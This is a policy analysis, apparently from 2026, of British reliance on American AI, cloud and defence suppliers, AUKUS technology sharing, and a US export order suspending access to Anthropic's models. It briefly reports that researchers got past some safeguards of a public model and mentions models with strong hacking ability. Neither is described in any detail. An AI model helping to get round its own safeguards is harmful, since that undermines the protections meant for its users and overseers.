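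Arondite, a defence company with 80 employees, gets £3.1 million of this. The Royal Navy, the Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use its Cobalt software to run missions. The new project, Sovereign Harness, will let them swap the AI model inside a system for one from another supplier without replacing the rest.

Something like this could have helped the Pentagon when it had to replace Claude. But a connector that accepts several models removes only part of the work of switching. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so each replacement still needs testing on the task, and users need to learn its weaknesses. The harness also contains no model of its own, so if all the good models came from American companies under the same export rule, the MOD could lose access to all of them at once, despite being able to switch suppliers.

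Doubleword's £2 million contract would partly protect Britain from an American cut-off. Over 18 months, the company will run open-weight models for the government on machines in Britain, and it hopes to halve the cost. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a department that worries about American control may also hesitate to put a Chinese model on a military network. Shortages of power and planning permission for British data centres also limit how many people such a service can reach.

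Cosine, a London company founded in 2023, wants to build its own model, Lumen Sovereign. The programme has given the company time to train it on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Tech.eu reports that Cosine is using its own data throughout instead of adapting somebody else's open model, and that customers will run Lumen Sovereign on their own machines, with no outside connection. BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and Leonardo UK have signed memoranda to help design it. Cosine intends to have it ready for use by the end of 2026.

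Cosine calls Lumen Sovereign Britain's first sovereign frontier model. "Sovereign" is mostly fair, although Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips. "Frontier" is doubtful, because the Chinese laboratories have far more money and computing power than Cosine and are still months behind the best American models. Lumen Sovereign could still replace an American coding assistant on a secret network, or search a company's software for weaknesses, where security rules exclude foreign AI. It would not replace Palantir's platform, Google's cloud, or the strongest American models for difficult cyber work, where the gap between the best models and the others is largest.

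### The Google and Palantir contracts

The British government buys most of its cloud services from Amazon and Microsoft, which together may supply as much as 80%. For its most sensitive work, the MOD chose Google, under a £400 million contract announced in September 2025. Google is providing an "air-gapped" cloud, which is physically disconnected from the internet but can still run Google's AI tools on site. Google Cloud (2025) promises that the data will stay on British territory under the MOD's direct control and that a specialist team in Britain will manage the technology. The system will also improve secure communications with the United States, according to the UK government's *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened*.

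Palantir supplies the layer above, which brings data together and presents it to commanders. The MOD first signed a three-year, £75 million general agreement with the company in 2022. The current one, worth £240.6 million, runs from April 2026 to March 2029, so the yearly cost has more than tripled. A separate partnership from September 2025 covers decision support and targeting. The UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* says this partnership could lead to work worth up to £750 million over five years. In return, Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain.

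The Ministry of Defence awarded the £240.6 million agreement without a competition because only Palantir can license and fully support the system that the ministry's data tools now run on, according to *UK5* (2025), the formal notice of the decision. The notice adds that a new supplier would have to rebuild the system, get it approved again at each level of secrecy and retrain the staff. The change would also disrupt current operations and the connection to allies who use Palantir.

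A parliamentary committee found in June that Palantir is not the only company that can provide this kind of software, and called its growing role in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness" (UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026)). These findings can both be right, because other companies could have built such a system in 2022, but the MOD has since spent years building on Palantir's, and each new agreement makes it more expensive to change supplier.

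The table lists the main outside dependencies. Neither the MOD nor its suppliers publish how long British forces could manage without each one, so the last column is an estimate based on how the supplier delivers it.

| Layer | Main outside source | What Britain would keep | How soon a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, with TSMC as manufacturer | Machines already installed | Years |
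| Ordinary cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft | Any data it has copied elsewhere | At once |
| Air-gapped defence cloud | Google | The data and a working but ageing system | Weeks to months |
| Military data platform | Palantir | The data and the systems underneath | Weeks to months, if the software keeps running |
| Frontier models over the internet | American developers | Past results | At once |
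| Targeting software | Anduril, Helsing | Installed copies, probably | Unclear |
| Battlefield data | Ukraine | Models already trained | Months |

### The "kill switch"

British politicians use "kill switch" to mean two things. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wants ministers to have the power to shut down dangerous AI systems, as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports. More often, politicians mean an American company or the US government cutting off Britain's access.

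The US Cloud Act makes American providers hand over data they control, even when they store it abroad. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, told Bloomberg that the act gives Washington a legal kill switch (The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026)), but an order to stop serving a customer would more likely rest on sanctions or export controls. The difference matters for the MOD because an air-gapped system can keep data out of reach of Google's staff, but it cannot guarantee that Google will go on repairing and updating the system.

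American sanctions have already disrupted the International Criminal Court, which relied on an American supplier. In a Commons debate in March, the MP Martin Wrigley cited the case of the court's chief prosecutor, who reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him (Hansard, 2026). Microsoft denies that it stopped serving the court as a whole.

A more recent case is closer to Britain's position. In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Onwurah told the Commons that this proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners in general, so it affected Britain without anyone having to decide to punish it.

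In October, critics accused Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, of slowing its connections in Ukraine so that Ukrainian forces could not track Russian drones. Musk answered that the US military, and ultimately the president, decide any limits on Starshield, the military version. *Ukraine Shows Why We Can’t Trust Palantir* (Cellan-Jones, 2026), a commentary article, treats this as a warning to Britain. The accusation does not prove that anyone slowed the service for that purpose, but Musk's answer leaves little doubt that Washington could weaken an ally's military communications without switching them off.

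The United States seems more likely to cut Britain off through a general rule than by deliberately targeting British systems. The two countries share intelligence and plan operations together, so cutting off British commanders would also damage American operations. It would also alarm other foreign customers of Google and Palantir. These consequences give Britain some protection, though less under a president who has threatened another NATO member with annexation.

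### What ministers and suppliers answer

The MOD relies mainly on its contracts. In a written answer on 11 February, the Ministry of Defence (2026) told Parliament that Palantir "cannot unilaterally shut down the MOD's use of the system" or change the MOD's access to data without the MOD's consent. Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, said in a debate that the data stays in Britain and that the MOD controls the systems Palantir's software runs on (Hansard, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026).

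The contract gives Britain good protection against Palantir switching the software off in a dispute about money. It gives weaker protection against an American government order, because it binds only Palantir. Under such an order, Palantir would have to break either the contract or American law, and the penalties for breaking American law would probably be worse. A British court could award damages, but it couldn't force American engineers to resume work.

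Because the MOD controls the machines, Palantir probably could not shut down its software overnight. The software might still need licence renewals, updates or specialist help to keep working, and the MOD has not published those details. When Switzerland's army assessed Palantir, its experts worried that the software might need the company's specialists permanently on site, which could "limit the army's ability to act in crisis situations", according to TechRepublic's *UK Urged to Review Palantir Contracts*.

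Keeping ownership of the data may not be enough to protect secrets either. In *‘It beggars belief’* (Young and Cadwalladr, 2026), two anonymous engineers who work with the MOD say that Palantir poses a threat to national security. The article argues that the company could infer state secrets from the data passing through its systems without owning any of it. Anonymous sources are hard to assess, and being able to infer secrets is not evidence that Palantir has done so, but the MOD's statements about ownership don't address this risk.

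MPs also asked Pollard twice what Britain's exit strategy was. He replied that the MOD takes dependence on one supplier "very seriously", keeps all its contracts under review and wants more British AI companies to compete. He did not describe a way out of the Palantir agreement. The MOD had justified skipping a competition by arguing that leaving Palantir would be too disruptive.

Google and the government both say the data covered by the cloud contract stays under British control. When Bloomberg asked about the Cloud Act in October, the MOD cited "strict data sovereignty and security controls" and did not address the Act directly. Onwurah says officials don't know exactly how much the government depends on American providers. In April she asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about foreign technology companies, and he did not say in his reply whether the government intends to measure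 this dependence, according to Computer Weekly's *Science, Innovation and Technology committee chair questions UK’s tech sovereignty approach*.

In September the government accepted that relying on a few suppliers creates "single points of failure". It plans to use more suppliers, build more at home and work with trusted allies, but it rejects technological self-sufficiency as a goal. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokeswoman, says ministers still have "no plan" for a sudden cut-off (Koopman, 2026, *Labour warned UK at risk of foreign tech giants 'pulling the plug'*). She has a political interest in saying so, but the government's approach takes years to work, while a cloud service or an online model can disappear in a day. An emergency plan would need to identify the systems that must survive, maintain substitutes for them in Britain, and require units to practise using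 them.

In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, Tinline (2026) believes that Britain can develop its own AI without giving up its autonomy or the American alliance. This is plausible for individual systems. In April, for example, France moved its national health data hub from Microsoft to Scaleway, a French provider. Replacing the whole American cloud is much harder. Onwurah herself doubts that Britain could build a national competitor alone and would rather work with France and Germany. But OVHcloud, one of the leading French cloud companies, had revenue of about €1 billion in 2025, compared with $128 billion for Amazon's cloud business.

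## How do the allies share military technology and intelligence?

The United States and Britain share intelligence through Five Eyes and some military technology through AUKUS, and they now have to deal with AI in both arrangements. The United States has cut Britain off from a decisive military technology once before, when it stopped sharing nuclear weapons secrets in 1946, and Britain did not regain access for 12 years.

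### The nuclear precedent

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that an atomic bomb would need far less uranium than most scientists believed. A British committee developed the idea, and its findings helped persuade American officials to start a full programme. Britain could not build the enormous factories required while fighting the war, but the United States could. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the two countries combined their work, and British scientists joined the American laboratory at Los Alamos. A year later Roosevelt and Churchill privately agreed to continue cooperating after the war.

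Congress knew almost nothing about these promises. The McMahon Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, made it a crime to give nuclear weapons secrets to any foreign country, including Britain. Talks on restoring cooperation failed in 1950, after Klaus Fuchs, a former member of the British team at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

Britain had built its own atomic bomb by 1952 and a hydrogen bomb by 1957. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and American leaders became more eager to use their allies' science. Congress changed the law the next year so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" of its own, which only Britain had. Britain also provided bases for American bombers, which helped it secure the Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958. Under the agreement, Britain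 offered its designs, test results and plutonium, and the United States offered more advanced warheads, enriched uranium and a submarine reactor.

Britain regained access to American nuclear weapons technology because it had something to trade, but the bargain made it more dependent on the United States. It soon adopted an American warhead design and later bought American missiles to carry its warheads. The episode also shows that Congress can override a president's private promise by passing a law against it. Some of today's sharing arrangements have a basis in American law, while others rest on letters and press releases.

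### How Five Eyes works, and what AI changes

The McMahon Act did not restrict the wartime exchange of intercepted communications, which grew into Five Eyes. The 1946 agreement behind Five Eyes calls for partners to share nearly everything they intercept and decode. In practice, the agency that produces a report decides who may read it, and can mark it for its own country, all five partners or a named few. Recipients must ask before passing it on.

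Governments sometimes withhold intelligence from their allies. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because British officials considered American strikes on the boats illegal. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called the report false. If the report was right, Britain could do this because it controlled each piece of intelligence until sharing it.

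AI makes that control harder to keep, since a model is most useful when it can learn from raw data in bulk. Suppose GCHQ lets a partner train a model on British intercepts. The labels on the intercepts don't survive training, so the model's output may reveal their contents to a user who has no right to see them. GCHQ can ask for a document back, but nobody can reliably remove its influence from the model without retraining. It is safer to keep the documents outside the model. When an analyst asks a question, the software searches only the files that analyst may read and passes those to the model. This preserves the labels, but the model can't learn as much as it might from all the documents together.

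Partners can also share a model without sharing the data used to train it. An Australian agency could train a model to recognise a type of Chinese ship, send its partners the weights and keep the satellite pictures in Australia. That would save the others the cost of building their own. But five agencies using the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so one is less likely to notice what another missed. An outdated record like the one behind the Minab school strike would do more damage if every partner's targeting software used it.

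To share military technology or intelligence, allies need computer systems that can hold top-secret files and connect to each other. In July 2024 Australia agreed to pay Amazon at least A$2 billion over ten years for a top-secret cloud, partly so that its agencies could work more closely with American ones. British defence intelligence will use Google's tools for a similar purpose. The public evidence points to separate national clouds with links between them. An analyst in Canberra could use such a link to search files on American systems instead of waiting for a copy. However, a partner that keeps no copies loses access as soon as the owner closes the link.

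The five governments disclose little about these systems. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026) reports the results of AI discussions their home affairs and security ministers held in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. The ministers promised to work with companies on "timely access to frontier models", partly to strengthen cybersecurity. They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, and compared lessons from tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency.

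The communiqué does not mention shared models, pooled data or classified clouds. This is weak evidence that the agencies lack them, because these ministers deal mainly with borders, policing and domestic security, and other departments do most foreign intelligence work. The discussion of scrutiny may matter more. In August the five governments only discussed using the same warning signs, but if they agreed on them, a developer could face one set of questions instead of five.

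### The AUKUS exemption

Only three of the five countries share technology through AUKUS Pillar II. Besides AI and autonomy, it covers undersea warfare, hypersonic missiles, quantum technology, cyber and electronic warfare. Its most concrete achievement so far is a legal change that, since 1 September 2024, has let many military goods, and much of the software and knowledge behind them, move between the three countries without individual export licences.

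The American part of this "licence-free environment" is an exemption from ITAR that Congress ordered in its defence act for 2024. eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation among Australia, the United Kingdom*, the US government's online copy of the regulation, sets out the conditions. The sender and the recipient must each be a national government department, an American company registered with the State Department, or a British or Australian organisation on a list of Authorised Users. The transfer must stay within the three countries' territory, and its value must be below the level at which the government has to notify Congress. The item must not be on the Excluded Technology List.

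CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* reproduces that list. The list excludes the F-22 fighter, cluster munitions, many missile parts, classified equipment for attacking satellites, and various submarine and sonar technologies. AI has no entry of its own, so whether the list excludes a piece of software depends mostly on the weapon or sensor it works with, however advanced the AI is.

Britain and Australia have matching exemptions with their own lists of exclusions. Australia's draft law also created three new criminal offences for sharing defence technology with foreigners from countries other than Britain and the United States. Chennupati Jagadish, president of the Australian Academy of Science, complained that it "expands Australia's backyard" to take in the two allies "but it raises the fence", according to TRT World's *Australian law aims to enhance AUKUS tech-sharing, limits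 'foreign' access*. The law could considerably harm Australian science, because about a third of the country's research students came from abroad, more of them from China than from anywhere else.

The AUKUS exemption does not cover Canada, which has an older exemption with different terms. Companies asked the State Department to include Canada and to allow AUKUS goods to be passed on to other Five Eyes and NATO countries. The department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final version of the rule, rejects both requests. Five Eyes membership therefore gives a country no automatic right to the technology that the AUKUS partners exchange.

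### One piece of software, before and after

Suppose a British firm uses some controlled technical data from an American sonar maker to write AI software that lets an undersea drone steer itself and recognise objects on the seabed. Australia wants the software for Ghost Shark, the large undersea drone that Anduril developed for the Australian navy.

Under the old rules, the American company needed a State Department licence or agreement before it could send its data to Britain. The British firm then needed a British licence to export the software, and American approval to pass on anything that contained the American data. The software would also need retraining after delivery, because a model trained in the North Atlantic may do badly in the warmer waters off northern Australia. If Australian engineers sent controlled sonar recordings back to Britain for this, they could need an Australian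 permit too, so one product could require permission from three governments.

To use the new rules, the firm has to become an Authorised User. The UK government's *AUKUS authorised user community guidance note* (2024) describes a review by the Ministry of Defence, followed by an American one that can take up to 60 days. The Australian Department of Defence qualifies automatically under the American rule, but a private contractor in Australia has to be on the list of Authorised Users. The exemption doesn't apply to any transfer that involves a company not on the list. The firm must also check that its software is not on any of the three countries' lists of exclusions, which the State Department expects "will not align perfectly".

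| What the firm or its customer wants to do | Before September 2024 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Export the software from Britain | British licence | British open licence, with no individual application |
| Pass on the American data inside it | American approval | No licence, if the exemption applies |
| Send Australian recordings back for retraining | Australian permit, if the recordings are controlled | Registration and advance notice to the Australian Department of Defence |
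| Share design knowledge for a classified payload | American approval | Usually still American approval, but faster |
| Sell the finished drone to Japan | American approval, plus any national licences | American approval, plus any national licences |

The unclassified steering software would probably qualify for the exemption. The software that interprets sonar is less certain to qualify, because the American list excludes some systems that detect and track submarines, along with closely related data, even if they are unclassified. The list also excludes design and manufacturing knowledge for certain parts used only in classified drone payloads, which are the sensors, weapons or other equipment a drone carries. Allied engineers need that knowledge to help design a payload, so the exemption helps more with selling finished products than with designing secret ones together.

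U.S. export controls on undersea drones also depend on the drone's size. From September 2025, the U.S. munitions list covered uncrewed undersea vessels heavier than 3,000 pounds that can operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles, according to the U.S. State Department's *New ITAR 126.9(u) license exemption for uncrewed underwater vessels (UUVs)* (2025). Another rule, in force since 19 October 2026, narrows the controls on some of these vessels, the law blog CM Trade Law reports. Equipment removed from the munitions list usually falls under the rules for dual-use goods, which the United States relaxed for Britain and Australia in April 2024.

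The US export exemption for AUKUS partners applies only within the three countries' territory, but undersea drones are meant to leave home waters. In December 2025 the State Department added a second exemption for contractors who support the partners' forces in the field, so a British technician working with an Australian crew overseas could bring a replacement part. Britain updated its licence in April 2026 to cover exports to the three armed forces "including when deployed", according to the UK government's *Open general licence (AUKUS nations)* (2024).

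Even under the exemption, classified material needs security approval, and British firms must go through a separate process, called F680, before they release it to foreigners (UK government's *NTE 2025/21* (2025)). A British firm also needs American permission to sell a product to a fourth country if it made the product from American data or technical help received under the exemption. A firm that hopes to sell to Japan or Poland therefore has a good reason to keep American help out of its design.

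### How much the exemption is used

More than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorised Users by December 2025. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for the two countries against its list of exclusions and found that the list would have ruled out about 18% of them. It decided those requests in 16.6 days on average. This is reasonable for ordinary trade but less reassuring for Pillar II, because the 18% presumably includes much of the advanced technology that AUKUS was set up to share. The percentage also counts all requests equally, whether they are for a secret sonar or a box of spare parts.

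The sample also suggests that companies kept applying for licences they may not have needed. Some applicants would have failed another condition of the exemption, for example because their customer was not an Authorised User. Others were probably being careful, because a company that relies on the exemption by mistake breaks American law, and a licence gives it the government's decision in writing. In February 2026 American and Australian officials exchanged letters asking companies to use exemptions where they can instead of "defaulting to licence applications". The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026) adds that the letters do not change the law, so companies still have reason to be careful.

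Figures for the value of this trade are rare. InnovationAus' *Australia hits AUKUS tech trade milestone* reports that Australian companies exported more than $25 million of goods without licences in under six months. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, presented this as a success, but it is a small sum next to the billions Australia is spending on submarine yards alone. The figure also doesn't show how many of the sales would have happened under licence anyway.

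### From shared models to a torpedo

The three countries began testing shared AI before the exemption existed. In April 2023, at Upavon in southern England, they flew a mixed group of drones that worked with ground vehicles to find and track military targets. The teams ran one country's AI models on another's drones and retrained the models in flight. Both abilities would be useful in a war where the enemy keeps changing its camouflage.

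In a second trial, in South Australia later that year, testers attacked British and American robotic vehicles with jamming, lasers and false navigation signals to see how well they still worked. The governments also adapted AI for the P-8A, a submarine-hunting aircraft that all three fly, so that each country's crews could process sound from the others' sonobuoys (floating listening devices). The announcements of this work are decent evidence that the partners' systems can work together, but they gave no detection or error rates, so they don't show that a shared model finds more submarines than a national one would.

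On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers, meeting in Singapore, announced Pillar II's first "signature project", to jointly develop payloads for undersea drones. Naval News' *AUKUS Partners Announce Changes To Submarine Agreement* (2026) carries the full statement. The payloads are meant for surveillance, strikes, mine clearance, electronic warfare and the protection of seabed cables, and deliveries should start in 2027. Britain is contributing £150 million. Payloads are a sensible choice because the partners already have their own large drones, and if a sensor fits all three, they don't need to agree on one vessel. Australia has Ghost Shark, the United States can draw on Anduril's related Dive XL, and Britain has Excalibur, a 12-metre drone built in Plymouth.

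Export rules also complicate the project. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that the most sensitive work may need ordinary licences because the list of exclusions covers technology for classified payloads. The ministers promised in Singapore to narrow the list, but two days later the State Department had published no change. In December, it had rejected a company's request to relax the same entry, saying it still needed to review such transfers to protect critical technologies. Keeping the ministers' promise would therefore require the department to reverse that decision.

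Excalibur has provided the most visible result so far. In 2025 operators in Australia controlled it from more than 10,000 miles away while it was in British waters. In mid-September 2026 it fired a heavyweight torpedo there. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) calls this the first launch by either Britain or the United States from an uncrewed undersea vessel. The United States and Australia designed the torpedo together, so all three partners contributed. The firing shows that a drone this size can safely launch a weapon made for crewed submarines. Finding a hostile submarine, identifying it correctly and getting permission to fire are harder problems, and a single launch provides little evidence about them. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so a submerged drone may be unable to contact a human for that permission.

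### The new British–American partnership

Andy Burnham announced the torpedo firing on 22 September, before his first meeting with President Trump. He also launched work on a British–American partnership on AI and autonomy. Britain's RAID taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office will run it. They are supposed to speed up the delivery of systems that both countries' forces can use, especially to protect infrastructure, sea lanes and airspace. The announcement gives no budget, deadline or first product.

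The two bodies are a promising choice because both exist to get AI to units quickly. Both also belong to government departments that qualify automatically for the AUKUS exemption, but the exemption covers only export licences under ITAR, not access to commercial models. Congress wrote the exemption into law. The partnership has a weaker legal basis, so either government could let it lapse without a vote.

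The two offices also have different instructions on speed and testing, so a joint system will have to pass both countries' tests, or one country will have to trust the other's. Britain has something to offer in return for American technology, as it did in 1958. Its access to Ukrainian drone footage could be valuable to the Americans, though Ukraine would have a say in what Britain shared.

### Whether Pillar II has delivered

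Critics have complained for years that Pillar II produces more announcements than equipment. Dean and Nason (2025), writing in War on the Rocks, called it "a solution in search of a problem", because the governments had picked fields of technology before deciding what they needed them for. In August 2025, Abraham Denmark, who helped set up AUKUS in the Biden administration, and Charles Edel found the priorities "too broad and unfocused", according to The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused*. The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) finds that the three governments have done vital work, but it also acknowledges calls to narrow the agenda to a specific project or mission.

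The ministers partly agree with the critics. John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, admitted in Singapore that "for too long in AUKUS, we talked too much and delivered too little", but said this had changed. The UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* cites the signature project and £3 million for four companies working on the control of undersea systems. The later torpedo firing is better evidence of delivery than either, because it involved working equipment. The signature project also addresses the complaint about focus, since it concentrates on one type of vessel and a fairly clear set of jobs.

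In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 3 December 2026), Bryce Barros accepts that Pillar II has built useful ways to cooperate and experiment, but argues that a successful experiment doesn't give sailors anything to use unless it leads to a decision to buy. He therefore thinks the partners should start with a shared military problem, check whether existing equipment or better tactics would solve it, and use new technology only to fill the remaining gaps. He would judge Pillar II by how well its products meet agreed requirements and how long it takes to get from agreeing on a need to first putting something into service.

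Barros's test is better than counting demonstrations, and the governments can't yet show they pass it. Excalibur has fired a torpedo, but the first payloads from the signature project are not due until 2027. If they arrive on time, they will come seven to 19 months after the Singapore announcement, which is fast for naval equipment, but at least five years after AUKUS was launched in September 2021.

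## When do allies get access to the strongest American models?

Neither AUKUS nor Five Eyes guarantees access to commercial frontier models, so allies could get the strongest American ones in 2026 only if the companies chose to share them and the US government did not object. Britain had better access than almost any other ally in April, lost part of it in September and recovered at least some of it in October.

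"Access" covers several arrangements that can change separately. Public use means any customer can pay for the model. In pre-release testing, a body such as AISI examines a model before launch, often with its safeguards switched off. Defence use means armed forces or intelligence agencies run a model for their own work. In April Anthropic added another, giving a model with unusual hacking ability only to organisations it had vetted, for use in protecting software.

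### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but considered it too dangerous to release to the public. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes how the company instead gave the model to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Most were American. The only governments with access were those of the United States and Britain, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. AISI tested the model in April, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reports that British banks were due to get access next.

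Australian agencies reportedly got a briefing but not access to the model. Australia, like Britain, belongs to both Five Eyes and AUKUS, so Britain's early access probably had more to do with AISI's experience of testing Anthropic's models than with its membership of either group.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also defends networks, welcomed the decision. Press reports named 11 other countries, along with NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The list included India and Switzerland, which are not military allies of the United States. Anthropic sought organisations for which an attack on their software would do the most damage. For most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's estimate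 in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

An invitation did not guarantee quick access. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, ENISA still had to agree terms, including how much Anthropic could see of European systems when European bodies used Mythos on them. Any ally could reasonably worry about this, because an agency that uses the model to search its own network for weaknesses may reveal them to a foreign company.

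On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let federal agencies test their strongest models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The scheme is voluntary, and the threshold for which models it covers is classified. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that American agencies would see these models before any other country. The order does not promise that allies will get access next.

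### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. AISI helped to test those safeguards in the weeks before the release, alongside the US government and private organisations, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

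On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by News Times, quotes the text. The rule applied equally to a customer in Berlin, a British researcher in California and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

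Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration used export controls as a last resort. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor and that other public models could do the same things. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a law with a transparent and fair process.

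Anthropic later reported that testers at CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's department, considered both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the case for such a broad order looks weak. But this is Anthropic's account, and Lutnick gave no technical reasons in his letter to compare it with.

The shutdown hurt allies too. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts called for an end to the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Brussels opened talks with the White House because it could no longer settle the matter with Anthropic alone.

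Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use the model again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A British citizen working for one of these companies could use Mythos 5, but a bank in London still had to wait. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

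OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, also to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. DW reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release. Washington was therefore influencing who got new models even from a company with which it had no comparable dispute.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign organisations. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its international partners. ENISA did not get the model until September. Negotiations over its terms, rather than the government, caused some of the delay, but ending the licence requirement had clearly not restored the situation in early June.

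The settlement also strengthened the US government's claim to see new models first. Anthropic promised American agencies earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to help with their tests, and computing power for joint research. It said it hoped this would become a template for global coordination, but its list of commitments included no equivalent promise to allied governments.

### How an export order can reach an online service

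Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations, the American rules for dual-use goods and technology, which let the Commerce Department tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented. It was also the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq.

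It is not obvious that Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in London puts a question to Fable 5, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer travels. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers what the government might have been trying to control:

| What the government might control | Why it could count as an export | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
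| The model's weights | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model | Ordinary users never receive them |
| The model's answers | Some may contain information needed to build or use controlled items, such as hacking tools | Most answers contain nothing of the kind |
| Any use of the running model | Access gives a foreigner the model's abilities | Export rules have not traditionally covered using American software over the internet |

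Lutnick's order also covered the last row of the table, where the legal case is weakest. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover such access.

The order applied to allied citizens in the United States through the deemed-export rule, which covers the release of controlled technology by a company to a foreigner in the country. The rule covers a British employee on a temporary visa but not a permanent resident. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could keep some researchers away from the model they were needed to fix.

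The rule can also apply to indirect use. If an American company's programming tool automatically sends requests to Fable 5, a British employee who uses the tool could cause a deemed export without ever opening Fable 5. Companies that relied on the model therefore had to check their software as well as their staff lists.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of a model probably does not release its technology to the user. An Anthropic engineer who handles the weights probably does receive the technology, but a customer sees only answers. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The department could reply that a determined user can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation. But the deemed-export rule already exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though experts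 can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility that someone could extract the technology with enough effort is therefore a poor reason to treat every user as having received it.

Lutnick also relied on a provision about military-intelligence users in a limited group of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to the whole world. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Republican and two Democratic House members asked him to justify this. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the law requires for controls on emerging technologies. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to.

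Kessler also warned AI developers that if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order, the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). A company may still refuse to take part, but it now knows that the government can block its foreign sales before any legal dispute is settled. Even a developer with a strong case could lose weeks of sales before winning in court. One company sued over the June order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

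None of Britain's special arrangements exempted it from the licence requirement. The AUKUS exemption applies only to ITAR controls, and Lutnick's letter required a licence for every destination, which overrode the looser dual-use rules for Britain.

### September's restrictions

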